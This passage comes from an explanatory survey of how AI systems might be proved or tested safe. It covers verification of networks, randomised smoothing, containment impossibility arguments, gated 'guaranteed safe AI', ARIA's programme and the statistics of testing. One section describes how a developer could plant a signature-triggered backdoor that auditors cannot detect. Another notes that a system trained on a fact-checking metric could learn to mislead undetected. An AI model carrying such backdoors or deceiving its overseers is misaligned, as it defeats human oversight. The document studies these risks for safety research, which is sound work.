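Since *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second. Adding these ranges gives an output between 0 and 2. But each difference is the negative of the other, so at most one unit can be nonzero at a time. The output is therefore the distance between *a* and *b*, and its maximum is 1. The network satisfies a specification that the output never exceeds 1.5, but simple ranges cannot prove this.

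Tools recover the lost information in two ways. One is to keep formulas instead of plain ranges. For any x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the straight line through its two end points. Applying this to both units bounds the output by (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 + (*b* − *a* + 1)/2, which equals 1 because *a* and *b* cancel. The other is to split the problem into two cases. If *a* is at least *b*, the second unit is off and the first is at most 1. If *b* is larger, the units swap roles, so the maximum output is 1 in both cases.

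Splitting is exact, but each split can double the work, so tools calculate bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose. This method, called branch and bound, is the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 neural network verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each task consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, because a verifier that approves a faulty network is worse than one that gives no answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next year's contest, which again compared tools on speed and the size of network they could handle.

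The largest networks in this line of work have over a hundred million parameters. The 2025 tasks included VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million. The language model GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, over a thousand times as many. The difficulty of verification depends on how much of the input can vary as well as on the parameter count, so a huge network with one varying input value can be easier to verify than a small network with a thousand. The VGG-16 specifications range from changes to a single pixel to small changes across the whole picture, and the single-pixel ones are much easier because most of the input stays fixed.

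Rounding causes the same kind of problem for neural networks as for the absolute-value program. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) describes inputs that changed networks' answers even though a verifier had classified those answers as stable. Some newer tools, including the French verifier PyRAT, account for rounding.

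### Randomised smoothing

Another approach gives up on verifying the original network and builds a more stable classifier from it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture, run the network on each copy and return the most common label. The noise follows the normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p*A be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and *p*B an upper bound for any other label. The combined classifier then keeps its answer for every change to the picture smaller than

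R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, *p*A is 0.99 and *p*B is 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(*p*A) is about 2.33, Φ⁻¹(*p*B) is about −2.33, and the radius R is about 1.16.

The formula works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the winning label cannot lose many votes, however the network behaves. The method does not require looking inside the network and works for networks of any size. In practice, *p*A is estimated from a sample of, for example, 100,000 noisy copies, so there is a small chance the certificate is wrong.

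The radius measures the total change to the picture, calculated by squaring the change in every colour value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by using a second network to remove the noise first. A standard picture has 150,528 colour values, so a total change of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by about a third of one of its 255 steps.

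The certificate covers only the combined classifier and only changes of that kind. Rotating a photograph by ten degrees changes it far more than the certified radius allows. The certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer is stable, so a classifier that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can receive a large certified radius for that wrong answer.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

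Bound propagation treats a network only as a series of arithmetic operations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by first working out how the network solves its task. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to return the largest number in a short list. Gross and Agrawal later worked on Anthropic's library proofs.

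The simplest proof of accuracy is to run the network on every possible list. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists of four numbers when each number can take 64 values. Checking them all is feasible, but doing the same for longer lists would be impractical. These networks solve the task by giving more weight to larger numbers and then copying the number with the most weight. A proof that uses this mechanism can check small groups of numbers and combine the results, which takes far fewer steps.

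"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 102 proof strategies and tests them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs tended to guarantee lower accuracy, but among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of how the network works guaranteed higher accuracy. Proof length is therefore a useful test of whether researchers understand a network, since a vague explanation doesn't shorten the calculation.

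The main obstacle was noise, small irregularities in the trained parameters that aren't part of any mechanism. Their effects mostly cancel out when the network runs, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all go in the same direction. These allowances add up with each step. In a network with a hundred layers, they could make the guarantee too weak to be useful, even if researchers understood every mechanism in it.

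### Attempts on language models

Language models add another difficulty, a step called attention. The network scores how relevant each earlier word is, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights, which the network uses to take an average. Because the weights must sum to 1, changing one score changes all of them. Bounding each weight separately loses this connection, much as simple ranges lost the connection between *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*.

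*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) tackles this by optimising the softmax exactly. Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the average steadily towards that word's value, so the average reaches its maximum when each score is at one end of its range. Words with values above that maximum take their highest scores, and the rest take their lowest. For *n* words, a tool therefore needs to compare only about *n* combinations instead of all 2ⁿ.

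Even with better bounds, someone must still choose which property to prove. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert and colleagues (2021) certified small transformers that judge whether a text is positive or negative. They proved that replacing any of the words in a given sentence with synonyms would not change the verdict. This is a guarantee about language, but it covers only one sentence at a time and a network with two possible answers. A frontier model writes thousands of words, and nobody has a formula for identifying which texts would help someone build a weapon.

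*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues for matching types of transformer to simpler mathematical machines whose abilities theorists already understand. A weighted automaton, for example, reads a text one symbol at a time, moves between a limited number of states and gives the text a score. Such results can show that a design cannot perform a certain task, however long it is trained. They are less suited to showing what one trained model will do. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for probabilistic bounds on safety, which are weaker than proof for every input and closer to what testing can deliver.

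As of late 2026, a developer could not submit a proof that a frontier model will never cross one of Russell's red lines. Some theorists have argued that such proofs are impossible in principle.

### Rice's theorem and the containment of superintelligence

The basic impossibility result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

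The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that delete all files. For any harmless program P, they could write a new program that runs P and then deletes all files. The new program would delete the files if and only if P stops, so the detector could be used to determine whether P stops, which Turing proved impossible in general.

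*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to AI. It considers a hypothetical containment algorithm that predicts whether a program will harm people and halts it if so. A superintelligent system could run any program, so the algorithm would have to judge every program, and the file-deletion argument shows that it can't. The paper concludes that total containment is impossible in principle.

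Rice's theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular system is impossible to verify. It applies to seL4 as much as to AI, and engineers still proved seL4 correct. A practical verifier may also return "don't know", which a cautious operator can treat as a refusal. Certification already works this way, because the applicant has the burden of proof. A regulator can require the developer to supply a proof, which a computer can check easily, and reject any program without one, so it doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

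Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet some standard people have set. But they argue that developers can build systems from operations already proved acceptable, and can design each system so that it always stops after a finite number of steps. They conclude that alignment should come from a system's architecture and not from later checks on a trained model.

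Current models meet part of this condition. A network produces each fragment of text with a fixed amount of arithmetic, and a developer can cap the number of steps an agent takes. This makes the question decidable in principle, since one could check every input. But a model that has a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments and takes only 1,000 fragments at a time has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to check. Melo and colleagues also don't supply a set of proven operations for building a system as capable as a frontier model, or a formal standard that captures what people value.

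### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Undecidability arguments depend on considering all possible programs, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows a limit that applies to single, finite networks. A dishonest developer could give any classifier a backdoor, a hidden feature that lets someone who knows a secret control the output. The method uses digital signatures, the codes that let a computer confirm who sent a message.

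The altered classifier checks whether tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of some numbers, form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it gives the answer the developer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. The developer can turn any input into a trigger by adjusting those details, but nobody else can forge the signature without breaking the signature scheme. An auditor who can only run the classifier therefore has practically no chance of finding an input on which the two versions differ, however many inputs they test.

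An auditor who could read the program might notice the signature check. But for certain simpler learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues hid the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The developer tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses, and the result looks like an ordinary trained network. Hiding the backdoor this way relies on an assumption most experts accept, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently.

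The result also limits proofs of robustness. The paper constructs a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, although a small change to any input can alter its answer. An efficient verifier therefore cannot approve the robust classifier and reject the other. To avoid ever approving a bad network, it would also have to reject good ones of this type, unless their developers gave it extra evidence, such as a record of how they generated their random numbers.

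The construction requires a developer to plant a backdoor on purpose, and the version that remains undetectable under full inspection does not cover transformers. It does not show that existing AI models contain backdoors or that ordinary training produces them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that for some simple kinds of task, a user can cancel a backdoor's effect without finding out whether the model had one.

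## Proposals for AI systems with mathematical guarantees

Researchers can prove little about the inside of a frontier model, so some propose checking its actions instead. A separate program would allow an action only with a proof that the action is safe, or that its risk is below an agreed limit. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Russell, call this family of designs "guaranteed safe AI". They compare it to bridge engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

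### The world model, the specification and the verifier

The design adds three parts to the AI system. The world model takes the current state of the surroundings and a proposed action, and returns what could happen next. The safety specification takes a predicted course of events and returns whether it is acceptable, or how probable an unacceptable one may be. The verifier takes the world model and the safety specification, along with the AI system or one of its outputs. It returns a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or nothing. If it returns nothing, the action doesn't go ahead.

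A world model allows a proof to cover outcomes, such as whether a hospital loses power, and not only the relation between a network's inputs and outputs. The model has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can give a probability for some events, such as the failure of a sensor they have tested. For others, such as what a pedestrian will do, the model can list possible behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of them.

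Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For world models, the grades run from level 0, where the assumptions are hidden in the training data, to level 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 2 consists of learned models of cause and effect that people can test against known science, and at level 3, experts have fully audited such models. At level 4, someone has proved that the model follows from the laws of physics. At level 5, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed.

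Safety specifications range from level 0 to level 7. At level 1, human judges rely on their intuitions, and at level 2, an opaque AI system interprets rules written in ordinary language. Level 3 uses handwritten formal rules for a few easily expressed properties. Level 4 uses formal logic but relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts. At level 5, an AI system writes the specification in parts that people audit. At level 6, people write the specification themselves, and it covers safety comprehensively. Level 7 would encode everything people want in every context.

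The verifier's scale determines the strength of the guarantee.

| Verifier level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Runs improvised tests (1) or a standard set of tests (2) |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for failures, from outputs alone (4) or using the system's internal states too (5) |
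| 6–7 | Would cover every possible input if it ran forever (6), starting with the most worrying ones (7) |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has not yet covered when it stops |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read |

The paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. But a level 10 proof based on a level 1 simulator would establish very little, since nobody would know whether the simulator resembled the world. An examiner would therefore have to grade all three parts.

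### A self-driving car

Dalrymple and colleagues list a self-driving car among their examples, and David Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* sketches how to build a guarantee for one. A neural network drives, and a small verified program, the gate, can overrule it. The simplified case below uses illustrative figures and covers a single requirement, that the car never runs into the car ahead.

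Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). In the world model, the car ahead can slow down by at most 8 metres per second every second, and the self-driving car can slow down by at least 6. The self-driving car holds its speed for half a second before its brakes act. A car with speed *v* and braking rate *b* stops in *v*²/2*b* metres, so the car ahead needs 900/16 = 56.25 metres. The self-driving car travels 15 metres before it starts to brake and 900/12 = 75 metres while braking, a total of 90 metres. It therefore needs a gap of 90 − 56.25 = 33.75 metres. The gap is smallest when both cars have stopped, because until then the self-driving car is never slower than the car ahead.

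The verifier would prove that the formula for the necessary gap holds at all speeds. The gate would use the formula ten times a second to calculate that gap, and would brake if the network's next action would make the real gap too small. The theorem would hold whatever action the network proposed, so nobody would have to verify the network.

The gate also needs a measurement of the distance to the car ahead. Suppose a camera and a radar each give a badly wrong distance in one hour out of 10,000, and the gate brakes whenever they disagree. A crash then requires both to be wrong at once. If their faults are independent, the probability of this is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the certificate would put the risk of hitting the car ahead at no more than 1 in 100 million per hour. This figure depends on all of the following assumptions.

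| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The self-driving car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | Wet road, worn tyres, heavy load |
| The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² or less | It hits a lorry and stops at once |
| The brakes act within half a second | A worn part, or a delay in the computer |
| Each sensor is badly wrong in only 1 hour in 10,000 | Engineers tested it on easier roads |
| The sensors fail independently | Heavy snow blinds both |
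| The gap is large enough at the start | Another car cuts in |
| The car runs the verified gate on working hardware | A faulty chip, or a hacked update |
| The specification covers what matters | The car brakes safely, and a lorry hits it from behind |

Small errors in the assumptions can matter a lot. If a wet road reduces the self-driving car's braking to 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 71.25 metres, more than twice as long. If snow blinds both sensors once in a million hours, the risk is about 100 times the certified figure.

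Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a safety proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The gate takes 36,000 steps an hour, so even if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe hour is only 96.5%. To support the certified figure, ε would have to be about 1 in 3.6 trillion. Most errors wouldn't cause a crash, but the formula covers the worst case, in which every error does.

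The paper therefore adds a monitor that checks during driving whether the assumptions still hold. If the tyres grip less than the model predicts, for example, a backup controller takes over, because a moving car must still be steered after the main controller is switched off. The backup has its own, simpler specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

Manheim's specification comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. A car that follows them does not cause accidents if its sensors are accurate, though a negligent driver can still hit it. Limiting the guarantee to accidents the car causes makes a proof possible, but a regulator that has set a limit on deaths per mile would also have to count crashes the car did not cause.

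### Proof-carrying code and hardware

A proof that a program is safe is useless if the machine runs a different program. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes solving this problem with proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The computer would be "provably compliant hardware", built so that it cannot run code without a valid proof. Secure chips in drones, laboratory machines and other devices would check that an action meets agreed rules before allowing it.

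Tegmark and Omohundro describe how hardware that runs only programs with safety proofs might stop a terrorist group from using AI to make a virus and drones to spread it. The design program would not produce a virus without a proof that it was harmless, the DNA synthesis machine would not make one, and the drones would not take off. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the scheme to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically, so a developer without a proof could not run its system.

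They do not expect the most powerful approved programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI systems would discover useful methods, and other AI systems would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. Understanding how a network works has helped researchers shorten proofs about it, but so far only for very small networks. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubts that explicit software will ever match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, companies would have a strong commercial reason to avoid the scheme.

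Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that their approach is probably the only way to keep control of AI that is more capable than people. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough adversary may find. But even when a system is perfectly safe and a proof exists, people may fail to find it, and the shortest proof might be too long to write down. An adversary can also attack something the proof leaves out, such as the voltage supplied to a chip. For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about the hardware, which depend on a model of the physical world.

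### Modelling the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the best-known critique of these proposals, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the design of its landing computer, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

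In the comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws governing everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have precise models derived from those laws. Another commenter objected that nobody could work out from the laws alone how water freezes under pressure. In practice, engineers choose an approximation for each problem and check it against measurements, so the quality of the measurements limits how far their models can be trusted.

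Dickson adds that even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions, and that this data is often impossible to collect. Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Defenders of the approach reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. The proof for the car's gate doesn't require an exact figure for the tyres' grip, only that they grip well enough to slow the car at 6 m/s². It also doesn't require a prediction of what the driver ahead will do, because it covers every way that driver could brake, up to the limit.

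A model that allows for everything that could happen may make a system too cautious to use. If the car ahead might stop instantly, the self-driving car needs a gap of 90 metres, and on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into it. If any pedestrian might step out at any moment, the car could only crawl past a row of parked cars. The engineers must therefore exclude some possibilities from the model, and the proof doesn't cover the risks they exclude.

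Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, because the developer now has to convince people that the world model is accurate. Moving the problem helps with the car, since an examiner can test a few figures about brakes and sensors much more easily than a neural network. But auditing the world model could be as hard as auditing the AI if the system deals with whole economies or millions of users.

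The paper also replies that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system that could take control from people would need one to make complicated plans that work reliably. But the system might hold that model only in its own parameters, where nobody could audit it, and such an opaque model is only at level 1 on the paper's scale.

### Harms that resist specification

The proposal to verify DNA synthesis machines shows how much depends on the specification. Dickson argues that proving a machine can never make anything harmful to people would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a much narrower requirement, that the machine cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a list, though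 a new pathogen wouldn't be on it. For more caution, the machine could also reject anything not shown to be harmless. Manheim accepts many false alarms for the sake of this caution, but they would block some useful medicines.

Deception is harder to specify because it depends on what someone believes. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that an AI system never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network, which is difficult with opaque models. A measurable substitute, such as how often fact-checkers dispute the system's answers, might work until developers train the system to score well on it. The system could then learn to mislead in ways that fact-checkers don't notice.

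Another commenter on Dickson's essay shows that the problem arises even in software. A developer could prove that a program meets its specification, but a sequence of ordinary requests might still trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every other system the program might contact and every way each could fail.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. As with neural networks, this result concerns only the worst case. Manheim proposes a more practical approach of specifying responsible conduct instead of good outcomes, as the law does for people. This works where the rules are already precise,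 as they are for driving. Manheim accepts that people would have to develop new definitions of safety before the approach could address risks from AI acting on its own.

### How much AI can help

Dickson accepts that AI will probably help to write proofs, but expects it to help little with models and specifications until it is so capable that the help comes too late. Omohundro expected proofs that were easy to produce to transform safety. Omohundro's optimism about proofs was justified, as AI systems wrote millions of lines of them for existing software in 2026. But no program can check a world model the way a proof checker checks a proof. An AI system can draft a world model and search for cases that contradict it, but someone still has to compare the model with the world.

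Dickson's last objection, which would also concern a regulator, is about how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Chips can use digital signatures to report which program they are running, and sensors can detect tampering, so this problem seems solvable for software on trusted hardware. Someone would still need to inspect the hardware.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

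Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running the largest test of these ideas, a £59 million programme described in its *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with a "gatekeeper" verifying its outputs. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only with such gatekeepers.

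ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. One team was to spend 2026 and 2027 developing AI that could do the gatekeeper's work, but in late 2025 the agency stopped selecting the team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models seemed likely to gain the necessary abilities soon anyway. The agency moved the £18 million to its work on tools. It also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids. ARIA had wanted to show a safer alternative to offering dangerous AI through a general chat service, but companies were already making such AI openly available.

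Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026 in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*. She says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

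The programme is building open-source tools for teams of AI agents, including a common mathematical language for models and a database that accepts a claim only with its proof. One project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now testing AI tools with companies. In May 2026, Ammann still described certified control of physical systems as a future goal.

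For such systems, the plan relies partly on neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical function that is hard to find but much easier to check. In a power grid, for example, the frequency must stay near 50 hertz. Suppose each second the controller removes at least a tenth of the deviation, while changes in demand add at most 0.01 hertz. A deviation of 0.1 hertz can then become at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1 hertz, and the same calculation applies to every future second, so the deviation never grows beyond 0.1 hertz. For a real grid with thousands of interacting parts, a neural network would search for a suitable function and a verifier would check it. The guarantee would still depend on the assumed 0.01 hertz limit, which the sudden loss of a large power station could exceed.

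ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress, and doesn't say that world models proved too difficult. Still, the programme is now starting with software, where the model mostly has to describe a processor and list what an attacker can do.

### Uses that suit the approach

Guaranteed safe AI suits systems with a limited set of actions, a measurable state, well-understood physics and a safe fallback. Power grids, railway signals and industrial controllers meet these conditions fairly well. So do simple protections around AI, such as a chip that works only in approved places. A regulator could certify such a product much as it certifies an aircraft system, with software checking the proof and engineers examining the assumptions.

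An open-ended assistant meets few of these conditions. Its output is mostly language, which affects the world through what people decide to do with it, and nobody has an audited model of how that happens. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent under certain strict definitions. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is assumed to be safe, and a generally intelligent system always matches or exceeds human ability. A certifier could avoid the conflict by letting the assistant decline some questions that people can answer, but would still have to define what counts as a false claim in ordinary conversation.

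However, a proof could cover some of the assistant's actions. If the assistant manages someone's email and bank account, a verified gate could ensure that the assistant never pays a new recipient without the owner's approval and never transfers more than £200 a day, but not that it gives honest reasons when it asks for approval.

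## How much testing it takes to show a low failure rate

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, its developer can run it many times and count the failures. The developer needs a way to recognise a failure, but doesn't need a formal specification or access to the network's parameters. However, halving the claimed failure rate doubles the number of tests needed, and showing that failures are very rare takes more tests than anyone can run before release.

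### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and a tester runs it *n* times. If the runs are independent, the probability that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a tester who sees no failures rules out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value left satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

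*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The statistical rule of three says that if a system has no failures in n test runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, that bound is about 1 in 1,000. A product that people use a million times could therefore fail about 1,000 times, even though the testers never saw a failure. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 runs aren't enough to show that.

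The 95% is the minimum chance that the test catches a product over the limit, not the chance that a product that passes is within it. If developers submitted 1,000 products that all failed slightly more often than 1 in 1,000, nearly 50 would still pass a test of 3,000 runs. For 99% confidence, the 3 in 3/*n* becomes 4.6. If the tester sees one failure, the 95% bound becomes about 4.7/*n*, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 runs.

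| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, and 1,000 copies would finish the tests in the last row in 35 days. But an agent may work on one task for a day, and three million such tasks would occupy 1,000 copies for over eight years.

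The rule also applies to hours of operation. The figure for catastrophic failures in aviation is one in a billion hours. To show a rate below that, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

### Why more testing does not solve the problem

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. With one copy on test, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average to 114 years.

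Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. One program that Butler and Finelli discuss failed on 98% of inputs at first and on less than 0.1% by the sixth bug. Extending this trend, they calculated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In a command and control system they studied, twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

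Aircraft engineers reach very low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently, and some software engineers have tried the same approach. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system uses the majority's output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli calculate that the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

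Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so when one team makes a mistake, another is more likely to make one too. A developer who uses one AI model to catch another's errors should expect the same problem, especially if both were trained on similar data.

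Testing may also fail to reveal that failures are linked. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed the failures were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

Butler and Finelli found that testing can support very strong claims about systems that act rarely. If the flight system handled one input a day instead of ten a second, and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to about 16 months. They warn that tests of slow systems usually take longer than that, and that someone must also check whether each answer is right.

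### What earlier evidence adds

Testers rarely start with no information about a system. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with test results, to calculate how much that information would have to contribute. For an observer who starts out close to ignorant, the chance that a system will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

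After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who started with more confidence could reach 50% for the million hours. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, this observer had to put the chance at 46% before the test began, so the 1,000 hours of testing raised it by only four percentage points.

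Almost all the confidence must therefore come from somewhere else, such as the developer's record. If all *n* products made by a method have succeeded, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will not succeed. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software, and doing so for two generations of frontier models would be at least as hard.

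Proofs can add a lot to the assurance that testing provides. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that no such problems existed yet. The seL4 kernel arguably qualifies now, but frontier models don't.

Another solution is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that let nobody claim a chance of failure below 1 in 10,000 each time safety-critical software was needed. Plants that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. By the rule of three, a tester can support a claim of 1 in 10,000 with 30,000 trials without a failure, which is often feasible.

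Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held after 20 years. Faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, but more of the doubt was now about the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. AI testing has the same problem when another model does the grading. If the grader misses a fifth of failures at random, 3,000 clean runs count as only 2,400, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, clean runs provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs, however many there are.

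Littlewood and Strigini also denied that one numerical limit applies to all software, though others had read their work that way. A few lines of code that shut down a reactor allow stronger reliability claims than an air traffic control network does. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

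### Self-driving cars

In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

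A stronger claim requires much more driving. If the cars had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, showing this would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock allowed a 5% chance of wrongly finding an improvement and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road.

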